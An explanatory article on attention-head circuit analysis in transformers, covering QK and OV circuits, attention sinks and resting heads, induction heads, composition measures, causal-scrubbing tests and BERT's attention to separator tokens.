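# Attention-head circuit analysis in transformers: how heads rest on default tokens and what the analysis explains

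## What an attention head does, and why it must always attend somewhere

Transformers are the neural networks behind most large language models. Their distinctive component is the attention head, which copies information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. Attention-head circuit analysis splits each head into a part that determines where the head attends and a part that determines what it copies. It uses the trained weights to work out how multiple heads work together to produce a prediction. The method is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network.

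Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic set out the mathematics of attention heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), using models with at most two layers. They also noticed that when no other token matches, a head sometimes attends to a default token, such as the first one in the text, and moves very little information from it. Reading attention weights as a list of what influenced a prediction can therefore mislead, because the largest weight may belong to a token that contributed almost nothing.

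### From tokens to logits

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that ranges in length from several hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Each token position has a residual stream, which starts as this vector, and every layer adds its output to it.

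A layer normally contains a set of attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network. The heads move information between positions, while the MLP processes each position separately. Both take their input from the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and both add their output back to it. Because layers only add to the stream, a vector that an early head writes remains available to every later layer unless a later component cancels it by writing its negative.

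After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, which give the probabilities for the next token. The final vector is a sum, so each logit is too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, split it into one term for the original embedding, one for each head and one for each MLP layer. A researcher can calculate from these terms how much a single head added directly to the logit for "Paris", for example, but not how much it contributed by changing the input of later layers. Layer normalization complicates this because it rescales the stream before each layer uses it. Elhage and colleagues fold most of that operation into the neighboring weight matrices and treat the rest as a variable scaling factor.

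*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also treats heads and MLPs as nodes in a graph, with an edge wherever the output of one can reach another through the residual stream. In this usage, a circuit is a sparse part of the graph responsible for a given behavior. The word is also used more narrowly for either of the two parts of a single head.

### Queries, keys and values

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and the computation inside each head. Each head has its own four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. In the steps below, x_i is the residual-stream vector at position i.

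1. At every position the head computes a query q_i = W_Q x_i, a key k_i = W_K x_i and a value v_i = W_V x_i. These vectors are short, often 64 or 128 numbers.
2. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j gives a score for how well the two match. The head divides it by √d, where d is the length of the key. Vaswani and colleagues added this division because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, which they suspected makes the gradients used in training extremely small.
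3. A mask removes all positions after i, since a model that predicts the next token must not have access to it. The softmax function turns the remaining scores into weights, and these weights are the attention pattern at position i.
4. The head averages the value vectors using these weights. W_O maps the average back to the full size of the residual stream, and the head adds the result at position i.

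Vaswani and colleagues describe the last step differently, as joining the results of all heads in a layer end to end and multiplying them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to giving each head its own output matrix and adding up the results. Each head is therefore a separate unit that can be studied without the others in its layer.

### The QK and OV circuits

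Two of these matrices act on the same information one after the other. W_V acts on each vector before the averaging and W_O acts on the average, and because all of this is linear, one can multiply the two in advance into a single matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V. The output of the head at position i is then

h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

where A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j. The pattern A acts across positions and mixes the vectors of different tokens. W_OV acts on each vector, in the same way at every position.

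The scores simplify likewise. The dot product of q_i and k_j equals x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j, so with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K the whole pattern is

A = softmax(xᵀ W_QK x)

where x holds the vectors of all positions side by side, the softmax includes the mask, and W_QK absorbs the division by √d. Queries, keys and values have dropped out. The QK circuit (query and key weights) determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit (output and value weights) determines what it writes, given where it attends. Nobody would run a model in this form, because the combined matrices are much larger than their factors. A typical model in the study by Elhage and colleagues has 12 heads of 64 dimensions each, which makes W_OV a matrix of 768 by 768, although it can carry at most 64 independent directions from one position to another.

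Suppose a head attends from "barked" to "dog". The QK circuit makes the weight on "dog" larger than the weight on "the", and the OV circuit determines the vector that "barked" receives from "dog". For a given weight, that vector depends only on the source token, so two later tokens that attend equally to "dog" receive the same vector from it.

Elhage and colleagues justify the separation with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record every attention pattern, and then run it again reusing the recorded patterns. The softmax is the only nonlinear step in a head, and its outputs are now constants, so the head becomes linear. If a token attends to two positions with frozen weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the head writes 0.7 W_OV x_1 + 0.3 W_OV x_2, and doubling x_1 doubles its contribution. In a model that has only attention layers, and ignoring normalization, the logits become a linear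 function of the input tokens. They are the sum of the contributions from every path between token and logit, including paths on which one head uses an earlier head's output.

Analyzing models with MLPs takes more work. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) freeze the attention patterns, which they call "a standard approach". They also freeze the normalization scaling factors and replace the MLPs with a trained substitute whose units are more interpretable. For a given prompt, the direct effects of these units on one another are then linear. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the resulting graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why the heads attended where they did.

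Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later addressed that omission by breaking attention scores into parts. This is possible because a score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in the query-side vector when the key side is fixed, and vice versa. They also note that a single W_QK does not capture everything in the many models that use rotary position embeddings, which change the query and key maps according to position. Another limit they note is that a score explains only part of an attention weight, because the weight on one token also depends on the scores of all the others.

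### The sum-to-one constraint

The competition comes from the softmax. For scores s_1 to s_n, the weight on token j is

A_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_n))

The attention weights are all positive and add up to one. Only the differences between scores matter, so subtracting 100 from every score leaves the weights unchanged. A head therefore cannot avoid attending by giving every token a low score. At every position, it must distribute one unit of attention, even if no token is relevant.

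*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) used this constraint to explain why language models attend so heavily to the first tokens of a text. A head must still put unneeded attention somewhere, and the earliest tokens are convenient because more positions can attend to them than to later tokens.

The constraint leaves a head more than one way to deal with surplus attention. The head could in principle spread its attention widely and rely on the value vectors to cancel out, but it is simpler to put almost all the attention on a token with a very short value vector, which adds almost nothing to the output. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained a single head on a toy task that required zero output for some inputs and a copy of the input for the rest. Across their runs, the head learned to use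 a token with a near-zero value rather than cancellation. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax attention needs such a token for one kind of task. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that relaxing the constraint reduces or removes attention sinks.

### A worked example

For example, a head at one position might be able to attend to the first token of the text and ten content tokens. The first token always scores 6. When no content token matches, all ten score 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 403 for the first token and 1 for each content token, so the first token gets 403/413, or about 0.976, of the attention, and the content tokens share the remaining 0.024. If one content token matches and scores 10, its exponential is about 22,026. That token then gets about 0.98 of the attention, and the first token's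 share drops to 0.018.

A head's output also depends on the value vectors. Suppose the first token's value vector has length 0.1 and each content token's has length 5. Ignoring any stretching by W_O, the output can be no longer than the attention-weighted sum of the value vectors' lengths. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) derives this bound from the triangle inequality.

| | Attention, no match | Attention × value length | Attention, one match | Attention × value length |
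|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.976 | 0.098 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Content token that may match | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.982 | 4.908 |
| Other nine content tokens together | 0.022 | 0.109 | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| Total | 1 | 0.22 | 1 | 4.91 |

The head's output vector has a length of at most about 0.22 without a match and about 4.9 with one. Without a match, the head is resting, meaning it attends mostly to a default token, called its resting token, and adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Papers also call such a head dormant or inactive, or say it performs a no-op. Whether the head rests depends on the input, since the same weights produce an output more than twenty times as long when a match appears.

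The score of 6 is the threshold a content token has to exceed. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes this as an implicit gate. If the first token's value is close to zero, the head's output is what it would have written from the other tokens alone, multiplied by one minus the attention on the first token. In the example, that factor is 0.024 without a match and 0.98 with one.

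If the first token were removed and nothing matched, each content token would get a weight of 0.1, about forty times its previous share. The output would have a length of roughly 1.6 if the ten value vectors were perpendicular to each other, and 5 if they all pointed the same way. Xiao and colleagues ran into a similar problem in Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, when they limited its memory to the keys and values of the latest 1,024 tokens. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, reached 5,158 on a long book. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. Replacing the original four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their meaning. The experiment shows that the model relies on these positions to absorb attention, but it doesn't rule out that they also contribute something else.

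That distinction is why we keep a separate term, attention sink, for any position that draws a large share of attention from many others, whatever the reason. Fesser and colleagues find that some sinks in vision models pass on a substantial vector, and we cannot tell these from resting tokens by the attention pattern alone. They also prove a limit on the length of a resting token's value vector. If a token receives at least 1 − ε of the attention, the head's output is no longer than δ, and no value vector is longer than V, then that token's value vector is no longer than (δ + εV)/(1 − ε). With the numbers from the example (ε = 0.024, δ = 0.22, V = 5), the limit is about 0.35, compared with a length of 5 for a content token.

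### Value-weighted attention and ablation

In a plot of the attention weights, the example head would look about equally active in both cases, with a weight of 0.976 on one token or 0.98 on another. Value-weighted attention corrects this by multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector at its source, as in the table. The strongest entry is then 0.098 without a match and 4.9 with one. The idea comes from Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, who measure the vector's length after applying W_O. Elhage and colleagues use the length of the value vector itself. The two versions can differ because W_O may stretch some directions and shrink others. Both measure each source separately, so they miss any cancellation between sources.

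The length of a vector doesn't determine its effect on the prediction either, since later layers may not use a long vector or may amplify a short one. Researchers therefore also use ablation, in which they remove or replace a component's output and measure what changes. The replacement may be zero, an average over many inputs, or the output from a different input. The choice matters because, as Ferrando and colleagues warn, zeros can push a model away from its normal internal states.

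## Attention-only models with one and two layers

Elhage and colleagues first applied this method to transformers with no MLPs and at most two attention layers. They left out MLPs mainly because they had made much less progress in understanding them. Most of these models have 12 heads per layer, and all can read 2,048 tokens at a time.

A model with no attention layers only embeds a token and unembeds it. Its logits are W_U W_E t, where t is the token's one-hot vector, W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The logits depend only on the current token, so the model can at best learn bigram statistics, meaning how often one token follows another. The product W_U W_E also appears in every larger transformer, where it often captures pairs that no general grammatical rule predicts, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

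### The path expansion of a one-layer model

In a model with one attention layer, the residual stream at position i starts as W_E t_i. Each head h adds its output, which is Σ_j A^h_ij W_OV^h W_E t_j, and the unembedding multiplies the total by W_U. Multiplying this out gives

logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion, because each term follows one path from the input tokens to the logits. The first term is the direct path, which bypasses the heads and can only affect bigram statistics. Each other term belongs to a single head, so a model with 12 heads has 13 terms. A researcher can study them one at a time and add up the results.

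The matrix in brackets is the head's OV circuit, extended to the vocabulary at both ends. It has a row and a column for every token, and each entry shows how much full attention to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. Extending the QK circuit in the same way gives W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_E, which contains the attention score for every pair of current and earlier tokens.

These two tables describe a one-layer head almost completely. They omit position, which the researchers leave out of their equations because transformers encode it in several competing ways. A few heads in the one-layer models do attend mainly by position, including one that attends to either the current token or the one before it.

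### Skip-trigrams

Each head's term links an earlier source token, the current token and a possible next token. The QK table gives the score for attending from the current token to the source, and the OV table gives the source's effect on the next token's logit. Elhage and colleagues call such a triple a skip-trigram because any number of tokens may stand between the source and the current token. For example, given "Israel … K", a head attends from "K" back to "Israel" and raises the logit of "nes", which continues "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

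Most of the large entries in these tables correspond to copying. In the OV table, a source token raises its own logit, and in the QK table, a source token receives attention only from tokens that it could plausibly follow. Some heads copy words that the tokenizer has split. Tokenizers usually merge a space with the word after it, so " Ralph" is one token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph becomes "R" and "alph". When "R" is the current token, such a head attends back to " Ralph" and raises the logit of "alph".

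Skip-trigrams are easy to misread. The softmax only compares scores at a single position, so a score of 5 for one current token can't be compared with a score of 5 for another. Different heads can also perform the same function, so a zero in one head's table may only mean that another head already performs it.

### "Keep in mind" and "keep at bay"

A one-layer head makes a characteristic kind of error, because it stores a three-way relation in two tables that each cover only two of the tokens. Suppose a head raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The OV table then has to raise "mind" and "bay" whenever the head attends to "keep", whatever the current token is. In this made-up example, full attention to "keep" adds 4 to the logit of "mind" and 3 to the logit of "bay":

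| Current token | Attention to "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in" | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| "at" | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The head also raises the logits for "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Attention scales the "mind" and "bay" logits by the same factor, so "mind" gains more than "bay" after both "in" and "at", and no attention pattern can make "bay" gain more after "at".

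Other parts of the model can reduce the error. Neel Nanda, one of the paper's authors, points out in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that a model can put the two skip-trigrams in separate heads with different OV circuits. The direct path can also favor "bay" after "at", but it would then do so even in texts without "keep".

Elhage and colleagues found such errors in many heads, although they chose their published examples partly because they were interesting. They think the model probably gains more from sharing a head than it loses, but they did not measure the loss. The tables can explain mistakes that would look inexplicable from the model's inputs and outputs alone.

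### Counting the heads that copy

Each table has about 2.5 billion entries, one for every pair of tokens, so the researchers wanted a single number to show whether a head copies. They used the eigenvalues of the extended OV matrix M = W_U W_OV W_E. A vector v is an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue λ if Mv = λv. Here v is a weighted combination of tokens, such as all plural words or all spellings of one name. If λ is a positive real number, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination, which is a form of copying.

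A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many complex ones. In a head that copies, most should be positive. The eigenvalues of M take little compute to find, because AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so the factors of M can be reordered to give W_V W_E W_U W_O, which is only 64 by 64. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model copy to a significant degree, and the researchers reached the same conclusion by inspecting the tables.

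The weakness of the test is that positive eigenvalues only show copying on average. The eigenvectors of such a matrix need not be perpendicular to each other, so a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens that it should copy. A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show this:

M = [ −1 −3 ; 2 4 ]

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive. But the first column shows that attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the other token's by 2. Attending to the second token raises its own logit by 4. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal, here 3, so they can all be positive even when one diagonal entry is negative, if a larger positive entry offsets it.

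Elhage and colleagues also considered measuring the diagonal directly, or counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. These measures gave similar results, but they regarded none of them as a full definition of copying. In slightly larger models, they saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words rather than individual tokens. This information helps the model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs.

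"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" compares understanding a one-layer model to understanding a very large linear regression. The algorithm is fully understood, but nobody can keep all the coefficients in mind.

### Three kinds of composition

A second attention layer can read what the first one wrote. Elhage and colleagues call this composition, and a head has three inputs through which it can happen:

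- In Q-composition, an earlier head's output affects the queries. It supplies information about the current position that helps determine where the later head attends.
- In K-composition, an earlier head's output affects the keys. It supplies information about the source position that makes the later head more or less likely to attend there.
- In V-composition, an earlier head's output affects the values, so the later head passes on information that the earlier head had already moved.

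Nanda illustrates query, key and value composition with the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is located in". If an earlier component detects "located" and marks the position of "in" as expecting a place name, a later head can use that mark in its query. An earlier component may also mark "Tower" as the end of a proper noun, and a later head can use that mark in its key. If the position of "Tower" already holds the information that the tower is in Paris, a later head can move that information to "in" through its values.

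Without composition, a second layer would only add more skip-trigrams. If the second layer of a two-layer model with one head per layer doesn't depend on the first, the model is equivalent to a one-layer model with two heads. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses this equivalence to interpret tiny models trained on a single task.

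The path expansion shows where each kind of composition enters. Write e_i for the embedding at position i and a_i for everything that the first-layer heads added there. The attention score of a second-layer head is then

(e_i + a_i)ᵀ W_QK (e_j + a_j) = e_iᵀ W_QK e_j + a_iᵀ W_QK e_j + e_iᵀ W_QK a_j + a_iᵀ W_QK a_j

The first term compares two tokens, as in a one-layer model. The second is Q-composition, the third is K-composition, and the last uses both.

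V-composition appears in the logits instead. When a second-layer head copies what a first-layer head wrote, the two act as one unit with the attention pattern A^(h2) A^(h1) and the OV matrix W_OV^(h2) W_OV^(h1). Elhage and colleagues call this unit a virtual attention head. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token form a virtual head that attends two tokens back. In a two-layer model with 12 heads per layer, the logits are the sum of one direct-path term, 24 terms for individual heads and 144 for virtual heads.

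The number of virtual heads grows quickly with depth. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and longer chains are also possible. The researchers suspect that virtual heads matter more in large models, where they could handle jobs too small to need an entire head, such as tracking whether a text is in the first or third person.

### Measuring composition, and a correction

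To estimate how much a later head h2 reads from an earlier head h1, Elhage and colleagues multiply their matrices and compare the size of the product with the sizes of the factors. For K-composition the measure is

‖W_QK^(h2) W_OV^(h1)‖ / (‖W_QK^(h2)‖ ‖W_OV^(h1)‖)

where ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Q-composition uses the transpose of W_QK^(h2), and V-composition uses W_OV^(h2) instead. The ratio is zero if h1 writes only in directions that h2 ignores. Two random matrices overlap a little by chance, so the researchers subtract the ratio expected for random matrices of the same shapes.

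In the two-layer model the researchers analyzed in detail, this measure showed significant K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads, but no significant Q- or V-composition. The first-layer head attends mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the token two positions back. Most other heads seemed to take no part in composition, so the researchers treated them as additional skip-trigram heads.

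The diagram that showed this was wrong. Chris Olah, a coauthor, later traced the error to the team's software library for multiplying large matrices efficiently. The library reordered the factors of a product, which leaves the eigenvalues unchanged but can change the Frobenius norm. For example, if u and v are perpendicular vectors of length 1, the matrix uvᵀ has norm 1, while vᵀu is 0. For K-composition, the faulty score measured how much the later head builds its query from the same directions into which the earlier head had moved information. An induction head needs that match, so the score highlighted the induction heads and filtered out other composition.

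The corrected diagram still shows strong K-composition with the previous-token head, but it also shows that two of the induction heads use another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens. The model therefore contains more composition than the paper first reported, and the apparent reliance on a single first-layer head was partly an artifact.

The measure works less well in larger models. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, applied it to GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, and found that pairs of heads already known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They then used singular value decomposition, which splits a head's matrix into 64 parts that each read one direction and write one direction. Some parts stood out clearly, including one that scored five standard deviations above the average for its head's parts.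 The decomposition worked for the examples of Q- and V-composition they tested, but not for K-composition, which induction heads depend on.

### How an induction head works

The heads that use K-composition in the two-layer model are induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Suppose that a text contains "Harry Potter" and later reaches "Harry" again. The two layers then work as follows:

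1. At "Potter", a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and writes into the residual stream there that the preceding token was "Harry".
2. At the second "Harry", the induction head in the second layer computes a query from the current token.
3. The key at "Potter" contains what the first-layer head wrote, so it matches the query for "Harry". The induction head attends to "Potter".
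4. The OV circuit copies "Potter" and raises its logit as the next token.

The key and the value both come from the position of "Potter", but the key identifies the preceding token, while the value identifies "Potter" itself. A single layer can't produce such a key, because before any attention, the residual stream at "Potter" contains no information about the token before it.

In the K-composition term, a_j is what the previous-token head wrote at position j, which is approximately W_OV^prev W_E t_(j−1). The attention score then includes

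t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV^prev W_E) t_(j−1)

If the matrix in brackets gives high scores to identical tokens, the head attends to position j whenever the token before j matches the current token. The head compares the current token with t_(j−1) but copies t_j, because the previous-token head has in effect shifted the keys by one position.

Induction is more powerful than the copying in one-layer models. A skip-trigram head copies a token only to places where the training text made it plausible. After "James", "Cameron" or "Brown" might be as plausible as "Bond". An induction head uses what followed "James" earlier in the same text, so it also works for names that never appeared in training.

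Transformers can also implement induction through what Nanda describes as pointer arithmetic. A first-layer head attends from the second "Harry" to the first and copies the first one's position. The second-layer head uses this position in its query, moves it forward by one and attends there. This is Q-composition, and it requires the residual stream to contain positions. The models in the paper add position information only when computing queries and keys, so they could not directly use this method.

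Training seems to add these mechanisms in order of complexity. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports that two-layer attention-only models first behave like models with no attention layers, then like one-layer models, and then diverge from one-layer models. When they diverge, information about simple skip-trigrams appears to decline in all heads relative to other information.

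### What the head does without a match

If the current token has not occurred before, an induction head has nothing to copy. Elhage and colleagues report that it then attends to the first token, which in their models is a special token that marks the start of the text, and does nothing. With the scores from the earlier worked example (6 for the start token, 10 for a match and 0 for everything else), the attention weights are:

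| Source token | Preceding token, as written by the first layer | Attention if the current token is "Harry" | Attention if the current token is "Ron" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | none | 0.018 | 0.990 |
| "Harry" | start token | 0.00004 | 0.002 |
| "Potter" | "Harry" | 0.982 | 0.002 |
| "waved" | "Potter" | 0.00004 | 0.002 |
| Current token | "waved" | 0.00004 | 0.002 |

Both columns show a head that attends almost entirely to one token, but only the first leads to a prediction. The researchers display value-weighted attention patterns for the two-layer model because the value vector at the start token is small. Attention to that token fades in these patterns.

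This account of resting comes from inspecting attention patterns in small models. It includes no count of how often heads rest and no test of what happens without the start token, and it does not explain how training produces the small values. Not every model has a special start token for heads to rest on. Nanda notes that GPT-2 was trained without one.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes the same two states in a different two-layer model. The model's second-layer heads often attend to the first token when the current token is new, and to the token after its previous occurrence when it is repeated. Even the previous-token head sometimes puts substantial attention on the start token, for instance when the current token is "Barcelona". The study doesn't report how much information moves in that case, so the attention pattern alone doesn't show that the head is resting.

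### Testing the explanation

An attention pattern on a familiar paragraph is weak evidence that a head implements a particular algorithm. Elhage and colleagues first looked at the opening of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, where induction heads helped predict the later parts of names such as "Dursley". They then drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary and repeated the sequence three times. Ordinary statistics of English can't help predict such a text, but the induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the previous occurrence of the current token. This shows that the heads respond to repetition itself and not just to familiar phrases.

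The researchers next tested the explanation on the weights. If it is right, the K-composition term should match identical tokens and the OV circuit should copy them, so both matrices should have mostly positive eigenvalues. In a plot of all heads by these two measures, the induction heads were all in the corner where both are strongly positive.

The researchers considered whether this test was circular, since they had chosen these heads for their strong K-composition. They replied that strong composition need not be positive and implies nothing about the OV circuit. The later correction makes the objection somewhat stronger, because the faulty score favored heads whose queries match what the previous-token head wrote. But their reply still holds, because a norm has no sign, so a head that avoided matching tokens could have scored just as high.

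### Removing paths by length

The low scores for V-composition suggested that virtual heads could be ignored, but 144 weak terms might still add up to something important. Ordinary ablation can't answer this, because a virtual head is a term in an equation and has no separate output to remove. Elhage and colleagues therefore devised a procedure that limits how many heads a path may pass through:

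1. Run the model normally and save all attention patterns.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save the output of each head, but add zeros to the residual stream in its place. The prediction now comes from the direct path alone. Record the loss, a measure of prediction error.
3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in step 2. Those outputs were computed from the token embeddings only, so the loss now reflects the direct path and the individual heads.
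4. Repeat, adding the outputs saved in step 3. These include what second-layer heads copied from first-layer heads, so the virtual heads now contribute too.

In a two-layer model, the fourth run restores the original prediction. The difference in loss between consecutive runs shows how much the additional paths help. Virtual heads had only a small effect, even taken together. The individual heads mattered much more, so the researchers divided these by layer and, based on the results, concentrated on the second layer.

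The procedure does not measure Q- and K-composition separately, because the saved attention patterns already contain their effects. An induction head counts as an individual head here, although it could not have attended to the right token without the first layer. The experiment therefore shows that information mostly reaches the logits through one head at a time, but not that the heads work independently.

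### A stricter test of induction

Later researchers tested the standard explanation of induction with causal scrubbing, which replaces every input that should be irrelevant under a hypothesis with the corresponding input from a different text. If the hypothesis is correct, the model should perform as well as before.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies causal scrubbing to an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads, on tokens for which induction is especially useful. The model's normal loss on these tokens was 0.160. Giving the two induction heads a different text raised it to 0.213. The researchers then measured how much of this 0.053 increase each hypothesis recovered, testing the queries, keys and values separately and then together.

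| What the induction heads may use | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token itself for queries and values, the previous-token head for keys | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads as well, but with attention patterns from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| The same, treating three first-layer heads as if they always attended to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
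| The previous-token head and those three heads without restrictions | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |

The simple explanation accounts for the values fairly well but only for about half of the effect of the queries. One reason is that some first-layer heads attend to every copy of the current token. These heads change the token's representation in the residual stream, and the induction heads have learned to use the changed representation. The previous-token head also doesn't always attend to the previous token. From "ve" in "I've", it skips the apostrophe and attends to "I".

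The last row recovers the most, but its claim is the weakest because it leaves four first-layer heads unrestricted. The row above it is more specific and still recovers 86%. Induction is therefore part of what these heads do, but the textbook two-head circuit is a simplification. The corrected composition diagram supports this, since it shows two induction heads that use more than one first-layer head.

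### What the framework leaves out

Attention-only models have no MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. Elhage and colleagues expect that attention-only analysis can explain even less than the remaining third, since many heads in normal models exchange information with MLPs. MLPs are nonlinear, so a researcher can't multiply out a path that runs through one.

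*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a small two-layer transformer with MLPs that uses essentially the same algorithm as an induction head. The first layer supplies information about pairs of successive items, and the second matches the current item with its earlier occurrences. But the second layer's queries, keys and values run mainly through the first MLP, even though an induction head doesn't need one. A norm ratio computed from the matrices of two heads would not account for that route.

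Layer normalization is a less serious omission. All of it except a scaling factor can be folded into the weights, but that factor varies across positions and layers, which makes paths through different layers hard to compare. This particularly affects virtual heads, because their two components may come from any pair of layers.

The size of the tables is a problem even where the mathematics is exact. A one-layer model with 12 heads has 24 tables, with about 60 billion entries in total. Eigenvalues summarize a table in a few numbers, but with the exceptions described above. The detailed two-layer results also come from a single model, and the researchers say that small two-layer models often, but not always, have such simple composition. They report that much larger models also form induction heads, again with K-composition from a previous-token head.

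### Attention as explanation

The framework also bears on an older dispute about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued that they often don't. Jain and Wallace constructed alternative attention weights that highlighted entirely different words, in a negative film review for example, but led to effectively the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random often changed the output very little. The weights explained predictions better in simple models that only average their input vectors.

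Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year in "Attention is not not Explanation". *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) reports their finding that the alternative weights performed less reliably than the learned ones. The existence of alternatives therefore did not prove that the learned weights explain nothing. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) adds that a faithful explanation should show whether an input made the prediction more or less likely, as well as how important it was. Attention weights alone can't show whether an input raised or lowered the likelihood because they are never negative.

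Elhage and colleagues answer the critics by specifying when the naive reading works, at least for attention-only models. If a head acts without composition, its attention pattern shows which tokens it copies from, and the OV table shows which logits it raises or lowers as a result, which the attention weights alone don't show. Composition makes the naive reading fail. With Q- or K-composition, earlier heads help determine the pattern, and with V-composition, the information a head moves may have come from a token other than the one it attends to.

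Their example is the induction head, whose attention pattern often shows directly which earlier token the model is about to repeat. But the pattern doesn't show that the match depended on the token before that one, or that a first-layer head had to move this information. Someone who looked only at the first-layer head would see that it attends to the previous token but miss its role in the prediction.

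Gradient-based methods, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input, can miss the same dependence. When a softmax weight A is close to one, a small change in its score hardly affects it. The rate of change is A(1 − A), which is 0.25 for a weight of 0.5 but only 0.018 for the weight of 0.982 in the example. These methods would therefore attribute little of the output to the preceding token when the induction head's attention is most concentrated on its match.

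Even a head that does not compose with other heads may be resting on a default token. Elhage and colleagues describe heads that act in isolation as straightforward to interpret, which is true only if one reads the OV circuit or the value vectors together with the attention pattern.

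## Heads in BERT that attend to the separator token

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues published the first careful study of resting heads, *What Does BERT Look At?*, in 2019, two years before the framework of Elhage and colleagues. They examined all 144 attention heads of BERT, a language model from Google, and found that many direct most of their attention to the separator token, which only marks where a passage ends. They suggested that a head does this when it has nothing else to do.

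BERT learned to fill in hidden words rather than to predict the next word. Its heads therefore have no mask, so each position can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Every input begins with a classification token (CLS), and a separator token (SEP) follows each passage. The base version has 12 layers of 12 heads each. "Head 8-10" means head 10 in layer 8.

### Where BERT's attention goes

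Clark and colleagues ran BERT on 1,000 random Wikipedia segments, each made up of two consecutive paragraphs and at most 128 tokens long, including two separators. A head that spread its attention evenly over 128 tokens would give the two separators about 1.6% of it. In layers 6 to 10, the separators received more than half of the attention. Heads in earlier layers favored the classification token, and heads in the last layers favored periods and commas. A separately trained version of BERT that ignores capitalization had a similar pattern, so the pattern was probably not an accident of one training run.

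Xiao and colleagues argue that first-token sinks arise partly because more positions can attend to early tokens than to later ones. This can't explain the preference for separators in BERT, where every position can attend to every token. Clark and colleagues point out that the two special tokens are present in every input and that training never hides them. Periods and commas are the most common tokens apart from "the". *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) also links the pattern to token frequency in the training data, although its evidence is correlational and varies considerably between layers.

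### Head 8-10

Clark and colleagues tested what individual heads had learned by treating the word that each word attended to most as the head's prediction. They compared these predictions with grammatical annotations of *Wall Street Journal* articles. In head 8-10, direct objects attend to their verbs, so in "sold the house", "house" would attend to "sold". The head picked the right verb for 86.8% of direct objects, compared with 40.0% for always choosing the word two places to the left. Head 8-11 links determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy. But no head covers grammar as a whole, and the best one found 34.5% of all relations, against 26.3% for always choosing the next word.

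Most words are not direct objects, so a head that specializes in them, such as head 8-10, has no function at most positions. In this head, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. An induction head similarly attends to a default token when there is no match.

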